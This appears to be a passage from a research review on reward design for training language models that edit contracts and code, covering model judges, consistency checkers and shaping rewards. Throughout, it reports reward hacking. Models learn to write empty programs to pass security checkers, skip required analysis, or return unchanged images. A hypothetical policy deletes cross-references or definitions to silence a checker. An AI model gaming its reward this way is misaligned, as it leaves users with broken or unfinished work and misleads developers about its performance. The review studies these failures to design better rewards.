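Suppose the judge's overall score for the same contract varies between readings, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the judge reads the sound and damaged versions once each, the damaged one scores higher about 45% of the time. For the damaged version to score lower 95% of the time, the judge would have to read each version about 195 times and average the scores.

Random variation does less harm in training than in a single comparison because it averages out over many documents, but the low weight doesn't average out. If a model can either correct the pointer or polish another clause enough to raise that clause's score by 40 points, polishing raises the average by 0.67 and correcting the pointer raises it by 0.5. A model that puts in enough effort would do both, but one that limits its effort has a reason to leave the pointer uncorrected. A single score for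 a long document also makes it hard to tell which edit caused a change, as it was with SH-PRM's section scores.

Judges can also notice the same fault and disagree about its importance. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer in a Thai bar exam that applied a legal rule correctly without citing its section number. One human examiner treated the omission as decisive and scored the answer 1, while the other two gave partial credit and scored it 7 and 8. Three model judges all noticed the missing section number and gave scores between these extremes. If such scores were used as a reward, this disagreement could easily be larger than the difference between a good edit and a bad one.

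### A general verdict or a pointed question

In the Korean experiment, readers whose scores didn't separate the two kinds of document could easily tell them apart when asked about consistency. A similar remedy for contract edits may be to ask judges specific questions about links within the contract.

| Edit | Question for the judge | What a correct answer would find |
|---|---|---|
| A: wider "Losses" | Which clauses rely on this definition, and does each still do what the parties agreed? | The indemnity in 14.3 now covers indirect losses |
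| B: new clause 9.3 | What does each cited clause say, and does the reference still make sense? | Clause 9.2 refers to the notice clause |
| C: "damages" for "Losses" | Does any clause use an undefined word where the contract has a defined term? | Clause 14.3 no longer uses the definition |

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Last Translation Benchmark*, explain why such questions help. Their benchmark contains 3,456 texts and other items that are hard to translate, each with rules describing the specific mistakes to look for. One sentence says that two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Leading models translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses. A judge without the rule might make the same mistake and approve the translation, but a judge with the rule checks whether the Czech word refers to men. The judge then needs less skill than the translator, because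 someone has already identified the difficulty.

But somebody has to write the question. This is easy for known kinds of links, because the question about edit A applies to every contract with defined terms. It's much harder for a dependency that no one has thought of.

Model judges also get specific questions wrong. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), one judge was wrong on 4.72% of checklist items, or up to 18.3% if every unreadable verdict counts as an error. At the lower rate, a judge that checked 60 references would make about three mistakes on average and, if mistakes were independent, would have a 94% chance of making at least one. But if it missed broken links at the same rate, it would still catch about 95% of them, far better than the overall score, which is close to chance.

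A judge can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had small models review answers, some of which relied on a clause that was no longer in force. When shown both versions of the clause, two of the models raised some objection to 62% and 76% of the faulty answers. When the objection also had to say that the clause was out of date, the figures fell to 33% and 24%. The models also objected to many correct answers. The stricter figures are uncertain, because the program that checked for this reason agreed with a human checker on only 35 of 50 replies. Still, training on the looser score would reward an editor for avoiding objections, many of which had nothing to do with the fault.

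A judge is less likely to reach the right verdict by luck if it must also locate the error. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, requires a model to quote the faulty passage, and another model checks whether the quotation matches. A contract judge could be required to quote both ends of a broken link, which for edit B would be the reference in 9.2 and the notice clause it now points to.

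### Cost, and damage that only a reader can judge

A judge who reads the whole document every time has to read far more text. Suppose a contract has 60 clauses of 500 tokens each, and training produces eight candidates for each of 50 edits. A judge who reads only the old and new versions of the edited clause reads about 400,000 tokens. A judge who reads the full contract for every candidate reads 12 million, 30 times as many. Läubli and colleagues point out that, with human judges, collecting the same number of ratings on documents as on sentences multiplies the cost by the number of sentences per document.

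One full reading after all 50 edits would take far less reading, but the judge would have to trace each problem back to the edit that caused it. A developer could also reserve full readings for edits that change a definition, a clause number or a clause that others cite. A spelling correction rarely needs one, and the results in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* suggest that the extra text could make the judge slightly worse at checking it.

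Full readings are most useful for finding damage to a document's overall intent, such as the ten reporting duties or the raised liability cap in the earlier examples. A judge who checked only a list of links would miss both problems, because every definition and reference could still be correct.

Even with the complete contract, a judge may not know why the price was low and can't tell whether the person who requested edit A wanted a wider indemnity or only tidier definitions. The judge also needs the instruction and, ideally, a note of the commercial terms. Without the note, a judge could approve an edit that replaced a hard-won exception with standard wording, since the models in *Generative Gap Filling* performed best with standard clauses.

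## Programs and models that check consistency

A *consistency checker* searches a whole document or codebase for parts that no longer match. It checks for a definite list of faults, so good prose elsewhere can't make up for a wrong clause number. The simplest checkers follow fixed rules and need no language model, while others use one to compare what clauses mean.

### Looking up every reference and defined term

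A rule-based checker for contracts takes five steps:

1. Split the text into clauses and record each one's number and heading.
2. List every definition and where it appears.
3. Find every use of a defined term and every phrase such as "clause 9.4".
4. Look up each use and each reference in the two lists.
5. Report references to missing clauses, capitalised terms with no definition, terms with two definitions, and definitions that no clause uses.

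This check takes a fraction of a second, so it can run after every candidate edit. It would have found the dead references in the defence template and the missing section 10.12 in the stock sale agreement. It also raises some false alarms, such as treating "section 2 of the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977" as a pointer to clause 2 or a company's name as an undefined term.

A language model can check for faults that rules can't detect. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) describes a system that reviews Chinese technical standards. A program first builds an index of terms, definitions and uses. A model then reads the index with excerpts from the text and checks for undefined terms, unused terms and gaps in the numbering. It also checks for terms that don't match their definitions and for multiple terms for the same concept, both of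 which take some understanding to detect.

Programmers have had tools that check consistency for decades. A compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, typically rejects a call to a function that doesn't exist. A type checker finds values of the wrong kind. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a function declares that a temperature is text and then does arithmetic on it. The type checker MyPy reports the mismatch without running the code. A linter looks for suspicious patterns, such as an unused variable.

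None of these tools can check whether a program does its job. As *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (2023) points out, a compiler can establish that a program is valid but not that it solves the problem. In the invoice example, a Python type checker would accept the new lookup function, because Python's types don't record which errors a function can raise. Java has a class of errors that calling code must handle or explicitly pass on. If the new error belonged to that class, the compiler would reject the unchanged invoice code.

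### What the rules make of the three edits

Edit B passes the basic check because the contract still has a clause 9.4. To catch the error, the checker has to record before the edit that 9.2 refers to the list of exceptions. After the edit, it finds the list by its text and reports that the list is now numbered 9.5 while 9.2 still refers to 9.4. Word processors can do the same job with automatic cross-references, which store a link to the paragraph and update the number. But those links disappear if a model rewrites the contract as plain text.

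The rules catch edit C only by luck. The word "damages" has no capital letter, so it doesn't look like an undefined term. If clause 14.3 was the only clause that used "Losses", the definition is now unused and the checker reports it. If another clause obliges the supplier to insure against Losses, the definition is still in use and the checker reports nothing.

Edit A passes every rule because "Losses" has one definition, clause 14.3 uses it, and all the references work. The checker could list the clauses that rely on a changed definition, which would lead a reviewer to the indemnity. But it would produce the same list if the edit had only corrected a spelling mistake in the definition.

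### Flaws planted in contracts

Catching edit A requires a checker that compares meanings. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models do this. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant flaws in real contracts and a second model to discard the weak ones. Three language-processing researchers reviewed a large sample and confirmed 98.6% of the flaws in it. The dataset contains about 7,500 altered contracts, made from around 1,100 originals, with nearly 24,000 flaws. Roughly half of the flaws conflict with another part of the contract, and the rest conflict with the law.

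One of the planted flaws is edit A in reverse. The original contract defined "Content" to include text, music, video and software. The altered version limits it to text and images, although a later section still grants the right to perform the content in public.

In the simplest test, models received original and altered contracts and had to say whether each contained a discrepancy. On commercial contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged more than 90% of the altered ones, but only about half of its flags were correct. Its scores imply that it also flagged about 95% of the originals, which makes its warnings useless.

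In a harder test, the models had to quote each faulty passage. The table gives results for conflicts within commercial contracts, with no worked example in the prompt. A false flag is a quoted passage that matches no planted flaw.

| Planted flaw | Gemini 2.0 Flash: missed | False flags | Gemini 2.5 Flash: missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as a repeated clause with a different effect | 49% | 45% | 43% | 76% |
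| Ambiguity, such as two definitions of one term | 59% | 57% | 49% | 78% |
| Inconsistency, such as two deadlines | 59% | 54% | 55% | 80% |
| Terminology, such as an undefined synonym | 69% | 70% | 55% | 81% |
| Omission of something another clause needs | 71% | 71% | 59% | 81% |

Edit C is a terminology flaw, a type that both models missed more than half the time. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 did worse, missing 80% and 74%. All four models missed omissions most often, probably because an omission leaves no faulty sentence to detect.

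These figures come from 2024 and 2025 models, and current ones are much stronger. Gemini 2.0 Flash also planted the flaws, which may have helped it recognise them. Some of the flags counted as false may point to real mistakes by the original drafters. But the scoring was generous, because a quotation counted as a match if it shared one sentence with the planted flaw.

### How false alarms add up

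In other work, false-alarm rates vary widely with the material. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) used documents that either contained one self-contradictory sentence or were sound. GPT-4o detected 79% of the faulty documents and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If a firm checked 100 contracts and ten of them contained a contradiction, it would get about eight correct warnings and 27 false ones at those rates.

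*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) suggests where false alarms come from. Its judge compared pairs of statements and wrongly reported a contradiction in 11% of pairs where the first statement supported the second, and in 31% of pairs where the first neither supported nor contradicted the second. When the judge compared passages from PDF documents, most of them nearly identical to an earlier version, it flagged only 9 of 396 pairs that had no contradiction. Contract clauses are often like the pairs with the 31% error rate, since two clauses can cover the same subject without agreeing or disagreeing.

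### Too many pairs to compare

A contract with $n$ clauses has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 200 clauses make 19,900. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of sound pairs, a lawyer has about 199 false alarms to read. A small similarity model can score that many pairs with little compute. Con Edison's reviser scored every pair to find related clauses, which Topollai and colleagues considered practical because each contract has relatively few clauses. A stronger model that reasons about each pair needs far more compute.

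Consistency checkers usually retrieve the pairs likely to conflict and examine only those. *LegalWiz* (2025) does this in stages on synthetic legal documents. After a quick filter, a small model labels each remaining sentence pair, and a large model checks only the pairs labelled as contradictions or labelled with low confidence.

Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, measured what each stage gains and loses. One of their collections consists of 100 personnel policies from a local government, with 1,755 clauses and therefore more than 1.5 million pairs. The researchers planted 100 contradictions and searched for them in four steps:

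1. A model adds a sentence to each clause saying what it does and whom it applies to.
2. A program keeps the 25 clauses most likely to conflict with each one. This leaves about 31,000 pairs.
3. A small model discards the pairs that clearly agree. This leaves 490 pairs, including 92 of the 100 planted contradictions.
4. A stronger model checks each remaining pair, with the five clauses before and after each of the two.

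The second step is harder than searching for similar text because two clauses can conflict without sharing many words. The researchers therefore had a model write an imaginary clause contradicting each real one, and favoured neighbours that resembled the imaginary clause. This raised the share of contradictions with a correct match among the top 20 candidates from 81% to 88%.

Including the surrounding clauses in the last step reduced false alarms the most. GPT-5.1 found 81 of the contradictions with 29 false alarms when given each pair alone, and 76 with 5 false alarms when also given the surrounding clauses. An exception in the next clause often explained an apparent conflict. The false-alarm counts exclude those involving a planted clause, so a user might see more.

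Asking a model to find the contradictions in a complete policy worked much worse. The two models tested this way found over 90% of the contradictions within a document, but fewer than 14% of their flags were right. Sami and colleagues also tried giving the verifier search tools and having several models debate a pair, but neither beat a single reading of the pair with its neighbouring clauses.

The verifier never checks a pair that retrieval drops. In *CLASH*, the first three steps lost eight contradictions and the verifier rejected another 16. The losses can be larger when clauses have different authors. In one test of independently worded statements, *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* found that only 84% of the contradictory pairs were similar enough to pass its filter. The filter and the judge together would have caught about 60% of the pairs.

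Checking for conflicts is easier after a single edit. If one clause out of 200 has changed, only the 199 pairs that include it can have a new conflict. The exception is a changed definition, which alters every clause that uses it. Five neighbouring clauses would be the wrong context for many contracts, because an indemnity in clause 14.3 may depend on a definition in clause 1.1. The index from a rule-based checker could supply the right definitions instead.

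### Damage that isn't a contradiction

Sami and colleagues call two clauses contradictory if there is a situation where both apply and nobody can obey both. By that test, none of the three edits creates a contradiction. After edit A, the supplier can comply with both the wider definition and the indemnity by paying more. After edit B, the cap is oddly "subject to" a notice clause, but nobody has to break one clause to obey the other. After edit C, the undefined word makes the indemnity uncertain, but not impossible to perform.

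A search for contradictions is better suited to the earlier example, in which one clause allows 60 days for notice and another allows 30. *CLASH* found five such conflicts in real documents that nobody had planted. In one, a university regulation bars employees without permanent status from filing a grievance about being dismissed, while another lets them file one when somebody misapplies a regulation.

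The new contract is consistent by itself, so the checker would have to compare it with the old contract, or with a statement of what the parties wanted, to catch edit A.

### Contracts written for a machine

Some contracts can be translated into a formal language, in which every clause has one exact meaning. A program can then search for a situation that satisfies all the clauses at once, and if there isn't one, the contract contradicts itself. Because this search covers more than pairs of clauses, it would catch the circular payment, acceptance and testing clauses from the earlier example. References in the formal language can point to the clause itself instead of its number, so edit B couldn't break them.

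*Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) tests a tool called ContractCheck on an agreement for the sale of a company. The researchers changed the seller's stake to 90% of the shares in one warranty but left it at 100% in the rest of the contract. They added a clause about the company's land, although under the contract the company had none. They also took a clause that makes an extra payment depend on the annual accounts and removed the duty to send those accounts to the seller. ContractCheck detected every fault, including this last one, which is an omission, the kind of flaw that language models missed most often in CLAUSE. The test was small, however, as it used one contract and faults that the researchers had inserted themselves.

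The main drawback is that somebody has to translate each clause into logic, and a mistake there makes the checker's result wrong. Words like "reasonable" and "material" have no exact value, and negotiators sometimes leave a point vague on purpose because they can't agree. Every edit to the English text also has to be repeated in the formal version. The method therefore suits standard agreements better than heavily negotiated ones. The researchers compared their contract with samples in drafting handbooks and found each of its clauses in at least 75% of them.

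Formal languages alone also don't catch the problem with edit A, because the wider definition of "Losses" is just as consistent as the narrow one. The checker would flag the edit only if someone had also specified that the indemnity must not cover indirect losses, much as a pass-to-pass test records behaviour that a code change must preserve.

### Ways to satisfy a checker

A checker makes an attractive reward because it is cheap and gives the same answer every time. It can also give a single broken link real weight. Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, turn the faults that their code checkers find into a score:

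$$r = \frac{1}{1+W}$$

Here $W$ is the sum of the faults' weights, which range from 0.5 for a trivial fault to 10 for a critical one. A program with no faults scores 1, and a single minor fault with a weight of 1 cuts the score to 0.5. By comparison, a judge who averaged 60 clause scores took off only half a point in 100 for the wrong pointer in clause 9.2. But each added fault lowers the score by less than the one before. Going from 20 minor faults to 21 lowers it by only 0.002, so a new mistake would be almost undetectable in the score of a contract that already had 20 false alarms.

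The larger problem is that a policy can avoid faults without keeping the links. In the services agreement, it has several ways to do so:

- It could delete "subject to clause 9.4" from clause 9.2. No reference is left to go wrong, and the cap now covers fraud, at least on paper.
- After edit C, it could delete the unused definition of "Losses". The warning disappears, and so does the evidence that the indemnity once had a limit.
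- It could add that clause 14.3 prevails over every other clause. That settles any contradiction with 14.3, but it also takes the indemnity outside the £1 million cap.
- It could leave the text alone, which never breaks anything.

Nobody appears to have trained a contract-editing model on feedback from a consistency checker, so the evidence comes from code. Yao and colleagues report that when they first rewarded a model only for code without security flaws, it learned to write empty programs or only comments. In *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026), a model had to analyze a script's faults and correct the script. It learned to skip the analysis because the penalty for getting it wrong was too small.

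People may also reject changes that pass a checker. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a user study in which reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed a security checker.

### Training on a checker, on tests and on both

Yao and colleagues then trained copies of the same model with different rewards. One copy's reward came only from tests of whether the program worked, another's only from a checker, and a third's from both. In one set of tasks, the model wrote database queries, and the checker looked for places where text typed by a user could reach the database as a command, a common security hole. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters.

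| Reward | Passes the tests | Passes the checker | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Tests only | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Checker only | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Tests and checker | 86% | 100% | 86% |

Training on tests alone nearly eliminated secure queries. The model had written them most of the time at the start, but the tests did not reward them, and pasting the user's text straight into the query is probably the easiest way to pass. Across three model sizes and three sets of tasks, rewarding only tests lowered the checker's pass rate in eight of nine cases, and rewarding only the checker lowered the test pass rate in eight of nine.

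This is some of the clearest evidence that training on a narrow signal can damage what the signal omits, and it is the kind of comparison the third claim calls for. It also counts against the hope that a model's good habits will outlast training, since this habit was strong and still almost vanished. But the damage was in short programs of about 200 tokens, where a careful reader could have found it, and the experiment didn't count broken links between distant parts.

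Other experiments found less conflict between the two kinds of reward. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four models on each of five rewards, only one of which required running the code. A reward from static checking, which examines code without running it, improved most test results for three of the models. For the fourth, Qwen2.5-Coder, it lowered the pass rate on one benchmark from 88.4% to 85.4% and raised it on another from 82.5% to 86.2%. A reward for valid syntax alone lowered the pass rate of another of the models, DiffuCoder, from 65.2% to 49.4% on the first benchmark. Static checking probably worked better because it finds many mistakes that would also make a program fail its tests, whereas a program with perfect syntax can still do nothing useful.

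Combining a checker with tests usually works better than using either alone, but it doesn't help every model. Robeyns and Aitchison based half of the reward on the checker, 30% on tests and 20% on correct formatting. Compared with versions trained without the checker, one small model passed more tests, one passed about as many, and the smallest passed 21.7% instead of 30.5%. For the model that improved most, the researchers also asked people to compare programs without knowing which version had written them. People preferred the program from the version trained with the checker in 78.6% of 159 pairs. This suggests that, at least for that model, the higher quality score didn't come only from gaming the checker.

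A checker can also have no effect because everything passes. In a pilot for *SecureCodeRL* (2026), no program from any of the models triggered the security checker, so that part of the reward was always 1. A basic contract checker would likewise not distinguish edit A from edit B, because both pass.

Kadam retested several techniques on recent models. In one test, Gemma 4 31B was trained with a reward for code that passed its tests and had no checker findings. When the system chose the best of four answers, the trained model's code had 12.9 maintainability problems per thousand lines, versus 19.2 for the original model's. A model judge rated the two about equally for readability, at 4.51 and 4.48 out of 5. On tasks in complete codebases, the trained model solved 13.7% and the original 15.5%. That is a difference of about two tasks in 113, which could easily be chance.

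Studies often don't measure such side effects. Only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality besides the one targeted for improvement and whether the code worked.

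## Rewarding an edit by the change it makes to the whole document

A reward can follow every edit and still take the whole document into account. To do this, a developer scores the complete document before and after each edit and rewards the model with the difference. Let $\Phi(D)$ be any score for a whole document, such as a judge's rating or the number of tests that pass, and let $D_t$ be the document after edit $t$. The reward for that edit is

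$$r_t = \Phi(D_t) - \Phi(D_{t-1})$$

Over a session of $T$ edits, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last scores remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \Phi(D_T) - \Phi(D_0)$$

The model's total reward therefore equals the improvement in the document, as measured by $\Phi$. Breaking a link and then repairing it earns nothing, because the loss and the gain cancel. If the reward counted gains but ignored losses, the model could earn more by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same link. In the 1990s, a learning agent that was rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal, but not penalized for riding away from it, learned to ride in circles and collect the reward on every lap.

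### The services agreement, edit by edit

Suppose the services agreement starts with a score of 100. As before, Edit A adds one point by improving the definition of "Losses" but lowers the score by two points at the indemnity clause and two at the insurance clause. Edit B adds a clause worth two points but leaves a wrong cross-reference in clause 9.2, which subtracts four.

| Step | Score afterwards | Before-and-after reward | Local reward |
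|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A widens "Losses" | 97 | −3 | +1 |
| Edit B inserts a new clause 9.3 | 95 | −2 | +2 |
| The model corrects the pointer in 9.2 | 99 | +4 | 0 |
| The model restores the old definition | 102 | +3 | −1 |

After the first two edits, the local rewards add up to +3, although the contract is five points worse. The local reward also gives the model no reason to make either repair, while the before-and-after reward is higher for the repairs than for any other step in the session.

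The penalty falls on the edit that lowers the score, which isn't always the edit that caused the damage. With the scheduling library in SWE-Maintain, for example, the score would have dropped only when later code needed the missing definition.

The editing system RLDE already rewards an edit by the change it makes, but only within a paragraph, and many small deletions can escape its penalty for lost text. Comparing every version with the original, instead of with the previous version, would catch the accumulated loss. If the model cut five tokens at a time from a 65-token paragraph, the first two deletions would still receive no penalty, but the third would receive a penalty of 0.05 and the fourth and fifth about 0.12 each.

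### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers have used rewards of this form since 1999, when Ng, Harada and Russell proposed *potential-based shaping*. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, sets out the method. It starts from a task that already has a reward, which may arrive rarely, such as a lawyer's verdict on the finished contract. To guide the learner in the meantime, the developer adds an extra reward for every move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$:

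$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the "potential" of a state, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 1, $F$ is the change in potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it.

The cancellation above shows why. For a session that ends, the developer can set the potential of the final state to zero, so the extra reward for the last step subtracts the document's remaining potential. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards then add up to $-\Phi(D_0)$ whatever the model did, so only the original reward can make one policy score higher than another.

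This is different from using the difference as the entire reward. Suppose $\Phi$ subtracts four points for each wrong reference and depends on nothing else, while a lawyer gives ten points to a contract that still says what the parties agreed.

| What the model does after edit B | Difference as the entire reward | Lawyer's verdict plus shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the wrong pointer | −4 | 0 |
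| Deletes "subject to clause 9.4" | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects the pointer | 0 | 10 |

When the change in $\Phi$ is the entire reward, deleting the reference earns as much as correcting it, so a flaw in $\Phi$ becomes part of what the model is trained to do. With shaping, the lawyer's verdict still determines which edits are best.

Wiewiora proved that, for a common family of learning methods, shaping has the same effect as adding $\Phi$ to the learner's initial estimates of how good each state is. Shaping can therefore speed up learning, but it can also slow it down if $\Phi$ is poorly chosen. The guarantee also covers only optimal policies. A language model usually stops training well short of the optimum, so it might keep some bad behaviors that a flawed $\Phi$ encouraged.

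### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, studied a related problem in which many learning programs act at once, such as routers that each choose where to send network traffic. They wanted to reward each program so that the whole system does well. Their solution compares the actual outcome with the outcome if one program had done something else:

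$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i)$$

$G$ scores the whole system, $z$ contains every program's actions, and $z_{-i}$ contains all of them except program $i$'s. The fixed action $c_i$, often "do nothing", replaces program $i$'s action. Wolpert and Tumer call this the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Researchers now usually call it a *difference reward*.

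The second term of $D_i$ doesn't depend on what program $i$ did, so any change of action that raises $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount. Much of what the other programs did also cancels, so $D_i$ reflects program $i$'s own effect more clearly. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, call these two properties "aligned" and "learnable", and extend the idea to rewards for behaviour over time.

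Giving every program the full score $G$ has only the first property. Wolpert and Tumer compare it to stock options, which work better in small companies because employees in large ones can hardly see their own effect on the share price. In earlier experiments, programs chose which night to visit a bar that was dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded, and difference rewards could do orders of magnitude better than the full score.

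For a contract, edits can take the place of programs. An edit's difference reward is the score of the finished document minus the score of the same document without that edit. The table shows the difference rewards for edit B and the correction that follows it.

| Edit | Local reward | Before and after | With and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the new clause 9.3 | +2 | −2 | +6 |
| Change the pointer in 9.2 to clause 9.5 | 0 | +4 | +4 |

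The insertion earns +6 because, without it, the corrected pointer would refer to a clause 9.5 that doesn't exist. The finished contract is worth two points more than the original, while the contract with only the new pointer would be worth four points less. If the model had never corrected the pointer, the insertion would earn −2 under both methods. Difference rewards can therefore reflect that two edits belong together. But the rewards here add up to 10 and the contract improved by only 2, so they aren't shares of the total improvement.

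Difference rewards can also be hard to compute. Removing an early edit may be impossible if later edits rewrote the same sentence, and each edit requires scoring another version of the document. Vidal recommends difference rewards for groups of learning agents, but cautions that it was not yet known how well they would work in more complex domains.

### A reply to the case for local scoring

SH-PRM scores sections separately because a single score for a whole report mixes each section's quality with the quality of all the others. Wolpert and Tumer objected to giving every agent the full score for the same reason, but their solution still accounts for how the agents' actions affect one another.

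A developer can reward an edit by scoring the whole contract before and after it and taking the difference. Anything the edit doesn't affect counts equally in both scores and cancels out, so if a model makes 60 edits, the reward for one doesn't include credit for the other 59. The difference still includes the edit's effects elsewhere in the contract, such as a new definition's effect on the indemnity.

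Rewarding an edit by the change it makes to the whole document works only if training credits each edit separately. Many methods instead compare the total rewards of several complete attempts at a task. Each total is $\Phi(D_T) - \Phi(D_0)$, and every attempt starts from the same document, so these methods in effect score only the finished document. Shaping rewards add the same amount to every total, so they have no effect.

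A better fit is to have the model write several versions of the same edit, score the whole document after each, and subtract the average from each score. Wolpert and Tumer found in theory that comparing an action with the average alternative, which they call the Aristocrat Utility, gives a clearer signal than comparing it with doing nothing. SH-PRM already compares eight versions of each section this way, so a developer could keep most of its method and replace the section score with a score for the whole document.

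### Running every test after each patch

For code, $\Phi$ can be the number of tests that pass, including the tests for all earlier requests. A patch that makes three failing tests pass and breaks one from an earlier request earns +2. A developer who considers regressions worse could count each one five times, and the same patch would earn −2.

*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, Satori-SWE, that rewards the difference between successive patches. The paper's own method handles a simpler case of credit assignment. When a patch fails its tests, the method restores the original code and lets the model try again, with the failed patch and the test results in its prompt. If the second attempt succeeds, the first receives a reward of 0 and the second receives 1, because giving both the final result would reward the failed patch.

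Two copies of Qwen3.5-4B were trained on 4,518 tasks and tested on SWE-bench Verified. In the test, all three models could see why their first attempt had failed.

| Model | Solved at first attempt | Solved within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9% | 36.3% |
| Trained on single attempts | 38.9% | 48.5% |
| Trained with FC-SWE | 41.7% | 52.8% |

The FC-SWE copy had also practised second attempts during training, so these results don't show how much the separate rewards contributed. Because every attempt restarted from the original code, damage couldn't carry over from one patch to the next.

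### Rechecking only the linked parts

Scoring the whole document twice may be unnecessary. In the formula for $Q$, an edit to clause $i$ changes only that clause's value and its links to other clauses, so a judge can calculate the same change in $Q$ by rereading only those parts. In the earlier example of a 60-clause contract, if each edited clause is linked to five others, the judge reads 1.2 million tokens instead of 12 million.

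*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) selects tests in a similar way for edits to functions in the programming language Rust, keeping only the tests that run the edited function. On average, these tests cover 87.9% of the lines in the developers' edited version.

The weakness is that somebody must list the links, and some of them, such as the one between the low price and the £1 million cap, aren't stated in the text. An edit can also create a new link, so somebody must update the list after every edit.

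### Waiting before giving credit

Some effects become visible only after further edits. A developer can wait for the next $k$ edits before rewarding edit $t$:

$$r_t^{(k)} = \Phi(D_{t+k}) - \Phi(D_{t-1})$$

With $k = 0$, this is the ordinary before-and-after reward, and inserting the new clause 9.3 earns −2. With $k = 1$, the insertion earns +2 if the model corrects the pointer in its next edit. But the reward then also includes the effects of any other changes in that edit, and a larger $k$ brings in more unrelated effects.

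RLDE's training spreads credit more gradually. When an edit turns out better or worse than expected, earlier edits share the credit or blame, with a weight that shrinks by about 6% for each step back. If the fifth edit is better than expected, the first gets about 78% as much credit as the fifth. This can reward an edit that makes a better one possible later, but only within the same paragraph, because Parkar and colleagues measure nothing beyond it.

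Developers can also wait to see which edits users keep, then reward those edits and subtract the work of repairing any damage they caused. Without the subtraction, a harmful edit could still be rewarded, because people often repair the damage and leave the edit in place. In the invoice example, the change to the lookup function would lose credit once a programmer had to fix the invoice code. Somebody would have to trace the repair back to that change, though, and a project's history rarely records the connection.

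### Round trips, and the temptation to do nothing

Laban and colleagues suggest using DELEGATE-52 for training as well as testing. A model would be rewarded for restoring the original document after each round trip, and the reward could be calculated using scores from the 52 parsers. But it could get a perfect score by leaving the document unchanged, or by keeping a copy of the original to restore later. Laban and colleagues therefore recommend also rewarding the model for following the instruction.

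An image-editing experiment shows that results depend heavily on how the developer combines the two rewards. In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model with two scores from a judge. *Execution* measured whether the model had made the requested change, and *consistency* whether it had preserved everything else. The table gives results on GEdit-Bench, which scores edits out of 10.

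| Reward | Follows the instruction | Image quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 |
| 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 |
| 0.6 × execution + 0.4 × consistency | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 |
| Execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 |

When the reward weighted execution and consistency equally, the model learned to return the original image almost unchanged, because doing so can score higher than an imperfect edit. For example, an edit that scores 0.3 for execution and 0.6 for consistency averages 0.45, while an unchanged image scores 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. Under the multiplied reward, the imperfect edit scores about 0.25 and the unchanged image scores 0.

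The multiplied reward still penalizes damage only lightly. A perfectly executed edit earns at least 0.6 even if it ruins everything else. If a wrong cross-reference lowered a contract's consistency from 1 to 0.9, the reward would fall only from 1 to 0.96. Contracts probably need a harsher penalty than pictures, where a slightly altered background rarely matters.

A round trip based on edit B gives a perfect score to a model that never updates the pointer, so training on restoration alone could also discourage the correction the contract needs.

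With a before-and-after reward, making no edit gets a reward of zero, which is more than a damaging edit gets, so a model whose edits usually make a document worse would still learn to leave it alone. If $\Phi$ also includes points for carrying out the instruction, a model that does nothing doesn't get them.

### Mixed rewards for code

Zhong and colleagues also multiply two rewards, one for keeping an edit small and one for code that builds and passes its tests. They wanted to stop models from rewriting more than necessary, for example by renaming a variable from `tmp_dir` to `td` during an unrelated change. Four open models made larger edits to other models' code than to their own in 14 of 16 pairings. Telling them to make the smallest possible edit didn't reliably help.

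Training halved the size of Olmo3 7B's edits. The edited code also built and passed its tests more often, except when Olmo edited code it had written itself. The edits were smaller even on tasks where the model passed every test both before and after training, so the reduction didn't come from leaving tasks unfinished. Smaller edits should disturb fewer links between parts of a document, but these edits covered one function at a time, and the test results don't measure damage elsewhere.

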